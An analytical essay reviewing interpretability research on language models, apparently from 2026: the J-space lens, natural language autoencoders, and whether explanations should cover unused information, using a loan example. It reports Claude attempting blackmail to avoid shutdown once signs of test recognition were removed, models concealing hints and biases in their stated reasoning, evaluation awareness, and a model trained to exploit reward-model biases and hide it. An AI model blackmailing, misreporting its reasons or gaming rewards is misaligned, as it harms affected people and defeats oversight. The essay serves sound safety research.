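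Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary, concludes that the different answers come from one shared representation. The swap shows that the computations use the same direction, but because it covered every position in the prompt, it doesn't show that they read it from a single place. Even the shared direction is clear only for some concepts, since swaps worked best for countries and usually failed for number words, which had little presence in the J-space. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that don't match the number words.

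### Information that works outside the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues next looked for tasks that use a piece of information without using its J-space form. They showed Sonnet passages in Spanish and swapped the J-space form of "Spanish" for that of "French" at the positions of the question. Sonnet then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages.

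"Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks, so its presence in the J-space was not evidence that a task used it there. The experiment is weaker evidence that continuing the passage bypasses the J-space, because the swap left the passage's hidden states unchanged and the model could still use attention to retrieve "Spanish" from them.

A test with line lengths avoids this problem. Sonnet had to continue text with line breaks at a regular width, which requires tracking the number of characters. No numbers appeared in the readouts, and the line break did not move when the researchers swapped any count in the forties for one in the sixties at every position. When they asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.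 They found the same pattern across 11 passages.

The model therefore used the character count whether or not the lens could detect it. When a model answers the question about the lease, the lens may show "notice" and "tenant" but not "working", even though the definition of "days" affected the answer. The lens may also show "working" when the model did not use it.

### Switching the J-space off

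The researchers also removed the ten most active token directions at every position across a range of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely outputs, to avoid just deleting the next word. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to near zero. Predictions on ordinary text changed much less, and Sonnet still wrote fluently.

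They then tried 14 tasks:

| Little or no change | Well below the intact, smaller Haiku 4.5 |
| --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | Open trivia questions (TriviaQA) |
| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD) | Two-step questions |
| Judging sentiment | Summarising |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translating |
| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies, decoding a cipher, writing sonnets |

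The remaining comparison used school mathematics problems. Sonnet did much better when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written steps replaced some of the steps it would otherwise have held in the J-space.

The trivia results contradict the general claim in Anthropic's summary that recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space. Multiple-choice questions and passages contain the right answer, but the model has to produce the answer to a trivia question itself. Much of the table shows the same difference, so the results may depend less on reasoning than on producing words that aren't in the prompt. Sparing the most likely next tokens only partly addresses this, because the lens also detects words that the model might produce several tokens later. The swaps are better evidence about reasoning, because replacing one step should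 lead to a specific new answer.

### A model that recognised a test

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that the executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. Before Sonnet had written anything, the readouts contained "leverage" and the start of "blackmail" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice. They also contained "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

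Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these two words and others such as "scenario" and "simulation", then ran six versions of the test 30 times each. Sonnet wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs (7%), up from none in 180. In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

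Nanda points out that part of this effect might have a simpler explanation than a silent belief. Removing the directions makes the model less likely to write words such as "fake" in its visible reasoning, and that reasoning influences what it does next. He still thinks there is some effect beyond this, because the original Sonnet never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. At a rate of 7%, nearly four of those runs would have included an attempt. This is modest support, since those runs may have differed in other ways.

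### What the lens misses

The lens has a direction only for concepts that are single tokens. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, can appear only as "prompt" and "injection". A definition such as "days means working days" is even harder to read out, because the lens produces a list of words, and a list containing "days" and "working" does not show that one defines the other. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) instead derives a direction from a description of the concept, and tests these directions by swapping concepts in 1,200 pairs of prompts. Natural language autoencoders can describe a state in whole sentences, but they require more computation and may invent details.

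Averaging also hides some of what a model uses. Suppose a feature raises the score of a word by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. Its average effect is zero, so the lens misses it, although it affects the output every time. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens favours "coherent" features, roughly those whose influence grows through the network in a consistent way. They argue that this bias explains the earlier results, but take no position on whether such features form a workspace.

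The average also contains noise. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that most of the signal comes from a small share of the pairs of positions, and proposed building the lens from those pairs alone. According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), keeping the top 20% of pairs made the lens better at finding unspoken concepts on five of six tasks in Qwen3-8B.

Before Nanda wrote his review, his team reproduced several of the findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts to compute the average. They also found Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" in the readouts for ambiguous sentences. Steering the model away from these tokens made it worse at working out the context, though the team calls this result preliminary. Nanda considers the lens good for generating hypotheses about a model's behaviour but weaker for confirming them.

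A reader's comment under the review supports this caution. The reader used the lens on Qwen2.5-7B to detect when the model had followed a hint without saying so. The lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a word-count method. This advantage was smaller than the reader had required in advance.

### The comparison with a global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues borrowed the term "global workspace" from a theory of human consciousness. In this theory, many specialised systems in the brain work in parallel and without awareness. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all of these systems. A person can then report it, reason with it, and use it for new purposes. This account concerns access to information, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has any subjective experience.

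In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the theory, see many close parallels between the brain and Claude, but also differences. The brain sustains the contents of its workspace through feedback loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass through its layers. In people, information also enters the workspace suddenly, in an all-or-nothing step called ignition. Dehaene and Naccache consider this step not yet fully demonstrated in Claude.

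The paper does contain some evidence of a sudden step. The researchers blended the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions and put the blend into ordinary sentences. In early layers, the hidden state varied smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to the state for one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed.

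Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study AI consciousness and wrote another of the invited commentaries, separate three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what happens to it there. The strongest is that the stream works like the workspace in the theory, connecting specialised modules. They find the evidence strong for the weakest claim but inconclusive for a unified stream, because the directions that the lens selects for their influence on later words could each exert that influence in a different way.

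The neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects to the method in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*. He argues that a lens built to find reportable contents will naturally find them, and that reasoning and flexible use accompany reportability. This is a fair objection to treating the experiments on report as a discovery. It is less convincing for reasoning, because the 90-question experiment could have shown that the remainder, which held most of each concept's variance, had most of the effect on the model's answers.

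Hoel's doubts about the boundaries of the supposed workspace are harder to answer. Gurnee and colleagues divide Sonnet's layers into three blocks, but admit that they set the late boundary partly after seeing the results and that the transitions are more gradual in some models. Hoel cites someone else's early analysis of open models, which found no sharp three-block structure. That analysis was not an exact replication, so it leaves open whether the blocks are peculiar to Sonnet.

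### Access to earlier positions

Even if the J-space is a workspace, it is narrow only at a single position. A 6,000-token lease takes up 6,000 positions, each with its own J-space contents at every layer, which later positions can draw on through attention. Gurnee and colleagues contrast this with human working memory, which loses its contents within seconds. Dehaene and Naccache likewise note that all past tokens remain available to Claude at once.

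In one experiment that shows this kind of access, researchers told Sonnet that someone might have planted a thought in its hidden states, and added the direction for "lightning" while it was reading the user's message. Sonnet did not mention lightning at the start of its reply, but named it when it had to say what the thought was. When the researchers switched off the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that were best at copying J-space contents between positions, the rate at which Sonnet reported planted concepts fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off random heads did not lower the rate.

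What enters the J-space also depends on the question. When the question before a passage was what the next word would be, Sonnet answered with an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the readouts. When the question was what part of speech the next word would be, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. In the lease example, the model processes line 40 before it reaches the question, so a readout there might lack "working" even if the model retrieves the definition at a later position and it enters the J-space there. To find out, a researcher would also have to check the readouts throughout the question and the answer.

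## Whether unused information belongs in an explanation of behaviour

Whether an explanation of an output should mention information the model held but did not use depends on what the person asking wants to know.

Suppose a bank gives a model a loan application that lists the applicant's income, debts, job and postcode. The model writes a rejection letter that cites her debts. A probe can read her district from the hidden states, but when the bank changes the postcode and reruns the model, the letter is still a rejection. The applicant wants to know why the bank turned her down, while the bank's auditor wants to know whether the model treats some districts worse than others.

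### The strict answer and the broader answer

On the strict view, an explanation of this rejection should cite only what affected it. The postcode made no difference, so it isn't one of the reasons, even if a probe can easily read it from the hidden states. Without a rule like this, there would be no clear place to stop, because the hidden states also carry traces of the date, the form's reference number and other details in the prompt.

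On the broader view, unused information also belongs in an explanation, because it can determine what the model would do with a different application or prompt. If the bank later added an instruction to consider local default rates, a model that had already inferred the district could follow the instruction immediately. An auditor may also want to know what information the model encoded, whether or not it affected the model's output.

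Suppose the model behaves as if it scored each application out of 100, took off 4 points for one district, and approved anyone with at least 50 points left. An applicant from that district who would otherwise score 30 ends up with 26, so the model rejects her with or without the deduction. Another who would otherwise score 52 ends up with 48, so the model rejects him only because of the deduction. The model treats the district the same way both times, but someone who looked only at the first decision would find no sign of the deduction.

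The postcode did lower the first applicant's score, so anyone giving a strict explanation has to specify whether it covers only the decision or also how likely the model was to make it. Even that doesn't settle every case, because the model might deduct points only from applicants who scored between 45 and 55. The postcode would then have no effect at all on the first application, and only a borderline application would reveal the rule.

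The strict answer has a different problem when either of two reasons would have been enough. Suppose the model rejects anyone who has large debts or lives in the district. If an applicant has large debts and lives there, changing only the postcode or only the debts leaves the rejection in place. Neither would appear to matter in a test that changes one thing at a time, just as removing one of two copies of the same information inside a model can have no effect. Changing both at once produces an approval, which shows that at least one of them mattered.

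### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers a way to separate these questions. Machine learning papers often call any hidden state a "representation". Harding uses the word as philosophers of cognitive science do, for something that helps explain how a system performs a task, and proposes three criteria for saying that a model's hidden states represent a property:

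- Information: the states carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: a state could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for a particular input.

Probes supply evidence for the first criterion. For the second, Harding proposes an intervention that removes the information, an idea close to amnesic probing.

In this framework, a task is a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. Whether a model uses information for a task therefore depends on the whole set, whereas the strict answer concerns a single output. If the set includes borderline applications, the model uses the postcode for the task even though the postcode changed nothing for the applicant with 30 points. Both answers can be right about the same letter, because the strict one gives the applicant the reason the model rejected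 her, while the broader one gives the auditor an account of what the model is disposed to do.

If the postcode makes no difference to the decision on any application the bank could receive, it meets only the information criterion. The case for mentioning it is then much weaker, and depends on what might happen if someone changed the prompt or retrained the model.

The third criterion is meant to explain failures. In one of Harding's examples, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an internal state can misrepresent a word's part of speech. In the loan case, the model's state might place a borderline applicant in the penalised district when his postcode is in the neighbouring one. If correcting the state turns the rejection into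 an approval, the error explains the rejection. The same error would not explain the decision on the applicant with 30 points, but the auditor would still want to find it, because the next applicant might be borderline.

Harding treats the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition. This fits the postcode example, because the postcode can meet the first criterion without meeting the second.

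### Evidence for six claims about the postcode

The four meanings of "encoded" apply to the postcode too. With two more, that the model received it and that it got attention, they make six separate claims:

| Claim | What supports it | What does not follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model received the postcode | The prompt contains it | That the model did anything with it |
| The postcode is recoverable | The injectivity theorem, in exact arithmetic, or a working reconstruction such as SIPIT's | That a later layer could read it |
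| The postcode is readable | A probe predicts it on new applications and does much worse when trained on random labels | That the decision depended on it |
| The postcode got attention | Some heads gave its tokens more than an equal share of attention, and the value vectors were not close to zero | That later layers used what those heads passed on |
| The postcode changed the output | Changing it, in the form or inside the model, turns this rejection into an approval | That it would change other decisions |
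| The model reported the postcode | The letter or the visible reasoning names it as a reason | That it really was a reason |

Claims that a model didn't use some information need just as much care. Low attention to the postcode doesn't show that it had no effect, and neither does the fact that the letter doesn't mention it.

The fifth claim is the one the applicant cares about. Changing the whole address would test it better than changing only the postcode. A new postcode alone may not match the street and town on the form, and the model might then reject the application because the address looks false. That rejection would not show how the model treats the district.

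The auditor might also ask whether the model considered approving the loan before rejecting it. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for this kind of information by testing whether a probe could identify a path that a model had not taken in tasks where it had to choose between paths. On paired cases, the first probe had an accuracy of 0.020, compared with 0.195 for a baseline that saw only the text and the model's choice. Follow-up work also found a flaw in the question, because a probe that can detect which option the model chose may be able to identify the other by elimination. If a loan can only be approved or rejected, a probe that detects "reject" can always give "approve" as the alternative.

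Sion then built pairs of tasks in which the choice stayed the same but the correct unchosen path differed, so elimination could not help. The probe was right 52.1% of the time, which is not distinguishable from chance (50%). Sion doesn't conclude from this that the model had no information about the alternative.

### Hints that models use without saying so

Researchers test the last claim, about what the model reports, by adding a cue to the prompt and checking whether the model reports that the cue affected its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert changed models' answers on hard reasoning tasks, but the models' written reasoning did not mention the cues.

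In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to models trained to reason at length. They put six types of hint in multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint influenced the answer. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omission. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

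Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. Models switched to that answer in 10,276 cases, which Young counted as uses of the hint. The share of these cases in which the visible reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

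The definition matters a great deal. Young scored every case in two ways. In one, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a keyword search counted any match as an acknowledgement and passed cases without a match to three other models.

| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and three models |
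| --- | --- | --- |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt list this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The reasoning almost always mentioned the professor, but it presented the professor's opinion as a reason in only a little more than half of the cases. A loan model's explanation could likewise repeat the postcode in a summary of the form without presenting it as a reason, and attribute the decision entirely to debts.

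The low figure for the earlier conversation may be partly an artefact. Any change to a prompt can change a model's answer, and some of these accidental switches will be to the suggested option, in which case the model has no use of the hint to acknowledge. Answers switched in only 650 of 5,976 runs with this hint, so accidents could make up a larger share of its switches than of those with the other hints.

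A keyword search found words about the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a keyword match doesn't show that a model recognised the influence, and the answer to a multiple-choice question may be too short to mention the hint. The gap would still matter to a loan applicant, who normally sees the letter and not the reasoning.

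All these tests apply the strict standard of use. They leave out every case where a hint made the model more confident in an answer it would have given anyway, just as a test of the bank's decisions would leave out the applicant with 30 points.

### Loan decisions with unreported reasons

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) provides the closest evidence to the postcode example. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues tested seven models on loan, hiring and university admissions decisions. They used a language model to suggest attributes that might affect a decision and to write two versions of each application that differed in one attribute. They checked whether the tested models decided differently between the two versions and whether their reasoning cited the attribute.

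Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applications 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application linked the applicant to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the version it rejected and as a minor one in the version it approved. The financial reason given for the rejection would have seemed sensible to someone who read only that response.

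The 3.7 points are a net effect over 2,500 pairs, which could come from, for example, 150 changes in one direction and 58 in the other. If a model's decisions also vary from one run to the next, religion did not cause some of these changes. The result is good evidence that religion affected this model's decisions overall, but weak evidence that it decided any particular one. An auditor can act on this result, but a rejected applicant would need further tests on her own application.

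In the hiring task, geographic proximity also affected decisions, but the models openly discussed it. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' backgrounds, and in the loan task it added that they were irrelevant to the decision. Such a remark shows that the model registered the information, but only a separate test could show whether the remark was true. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that their rewritten applications may have differed in more than the intended attribute, although they removed 42% of the candidate attributes to reduce this risk.

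Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, measured the gap in another way. They ranked the words of a question by how much each influenced a model's answer, ranked them again by how much each influenced the explanation that the model gave afterwards, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation:

1 − 6 Σ d² / (m(m² − 1))

Here m is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. Suppose the decision on a loan depends most on the postcode, then on debts, income and job, while the explanation depends most on debts, then on income, job and postcode. The difference is 3 for the postcode and 1 for each of the other words. The squares add up to 12, so the correlation is 1 − 72/60 = −0.2, whereas identical rankings would give 1.

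For two Llama models, the average correlation was between 0.11 and 0.22 with one method of measuring influence and between 0.39 and 0.46 with another. Training the models to prefer their more consistent explanations raised the correlation, but the improvement did not carry over from one method to the other. The scores therefore depend on what a researcher counts as influence. Even a perfect score would not show that an explanation is honest, because a model could use the postcode while writing its explanation without mentioning it.

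Visible reasoning can still be useful when it omits some influences on a model's behaviour. As Young notes, Baker and colleagues argued that it can help people spot dangerous behaviour without being a complete record of the model's computation. But models may produce less of it in future. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

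### How natural language autoencoders work

Another approach is to have a second model describe the first one's hidden states. There is some reason to think language models can learn to do this, because they can sometimes name a concept planted in their own hidden states. *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes two examples, the "lightning" experiment and an earlier one by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic.

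Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The first, the verbaliser, receives a single hidden state in place of a word's embedding and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the original hidden state from this text alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions and adjusts the reconstructor to bring its output closer to the original.

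They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean state)

Suppose two states are the single numbers 2 and 6, whose mean is 4. Always answering 4 gives an average squared error of 4 and a score of 0. Reconstructing them as 3 and 5 gives an average squared error of 1 and a score of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

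This objective does not require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs, the verbaliser's text became garbled even as the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries that another Claude model had written, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. The English is fluent largely because of these two measures, so its fluency isn't evidence that a description is correct.

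A verbaliser might merely reproduce the text that the model was reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) addresses this possibility with models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Versions of a model with different secrets received the same user message, so the message could not reveal the secret. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared the hidden states of such models with those of the original models and recovered the secret word for most of them. The hidden states evidently contained information that the models did not state but did use, since the secret shaped their hints.

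### Unspoken recognition of tests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests and benchmarks as tests. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted a response as showing recognition if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses showed recognition on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never said that it was being tested.

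Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives recognition rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% for conversations with real users. The comparison with real use is essential because checking 50 descriptions per response raises the chance of a false alarm. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 5% of responses would count as showing recognition.

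The measure also changed as expected when the researchers made prompts more realistic or pushed the hidden states towards or away from the idea of a test. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the same changes would have appeared if the state tracked only artificial wording or benchmark formatting. Their objection is a good reason to be careful with the 26%, because one description that counted as recognition noted only that the text fitted the format of SWE-bench tasks. A model could recognise that format without believing that someone is checking the answer.

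These rates also measure what the model registered, not what it used. Removing the relevant contents gives stronger evidence of use, as in the J-space experiment, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in a few runs after researchers removed them. Without such a test, the 16%, like a readable postcode, may reflect information the model didn't use. An auditor can still learn from it that good behaviour in the test might depend on the model recognising the test, which is worth knowing even if recognition didn't change any of the responses the auditor has seen.

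### An audit of a model with a hidden motive

In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI auditor a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to misbehave. Those researchers had first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases shared by "reward models", the systems that score answers during training. They had then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. The auditor's main task was to find the common cause of these habits.

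Anthropic reports that an auditor without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other tools. The choice of layer also mattered, because descriptions from a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not the reward models that connected them. The autoencoder did not significantly help the auditor find more of the odd habits.

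The rules of this audit fit the broader answer better than the strict one. An auditor won by showing that the model knew of its habits as documented biases of reward models, and did not have to show that this knowledge made it add chocolate to recipes. Training could have made adding chocolate a habit that no longer depended on any thought about reward models. To establish whether the knowledge affected a particular recipe, someone would have to remove it and see whether the model still added chocolate. But even if the knowledge was unused, an auditor who found it would have learned where the habit came from and what the model might do if it encountered a different reward model.

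### Why an accurate reconstruction need not explain

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests whether a description picks out the right state, not whether it correctly explains what the state does. In the loan example, a description might read: "A postcode in the northern district. The model is marking the applicant as a poor risk." The first sentence may be enough for the reconstructor to find the state. If the second adds nothing to the reconstruction, replacing it with a false statement about the model's purpose may not lower the score. If the second does improve the reconstruction, it raises the score by bringing the reconstructed numbers closer to the originals, whether or not it is true.

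Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that truth affects the score. Deleting individual true statements harmed the reconstruction more than deleting individual false ones, but the pattern was noisy. The statements were all about the text that the model was reading, so the experiment provides no evidence about statements such as "the model is marking the applicant as a poor risk".

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used one released autoencoder to test how well a description separates true accounts from false ones. The reconstructor served as the judge, which should favour the method because the reconstructor was trained with the verbaliser and its output could be compared with the original state. A true account of a state beat accounts of states from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat a fluent account that differed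 by a single false statement only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, this result is compatible with the 50% expected from guessing.

A description could therefore show that a state came from this application rather than someone else's, yet give little evidence for the right postcode over a wrong one. This was the easy case, because anyone could check the false statements against the conversation. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the descriptions get general topics right about 64% of the time but specific details, such as quotations and numbers, only 24% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming them by other methods.

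When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, the description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit theme in the description to a mouse theme, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's hidden state. The rhyme then changed as intended about half the time.

Šekrst and Geld recommend the same procedure for statements about what a state does. In the loan example, a researcher would change "poor risk" to "good risk" and compare the two reconstructions. If the reconstructions are the same, the reconstruction score does not support the statement. If they differ, the researcher can add the difference to the model's state and see whether the decision changes. The application with 30 points might still be rejected even if the statement correctly described how the model treats the district,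 so the test also has to include applications close to the cutoff.
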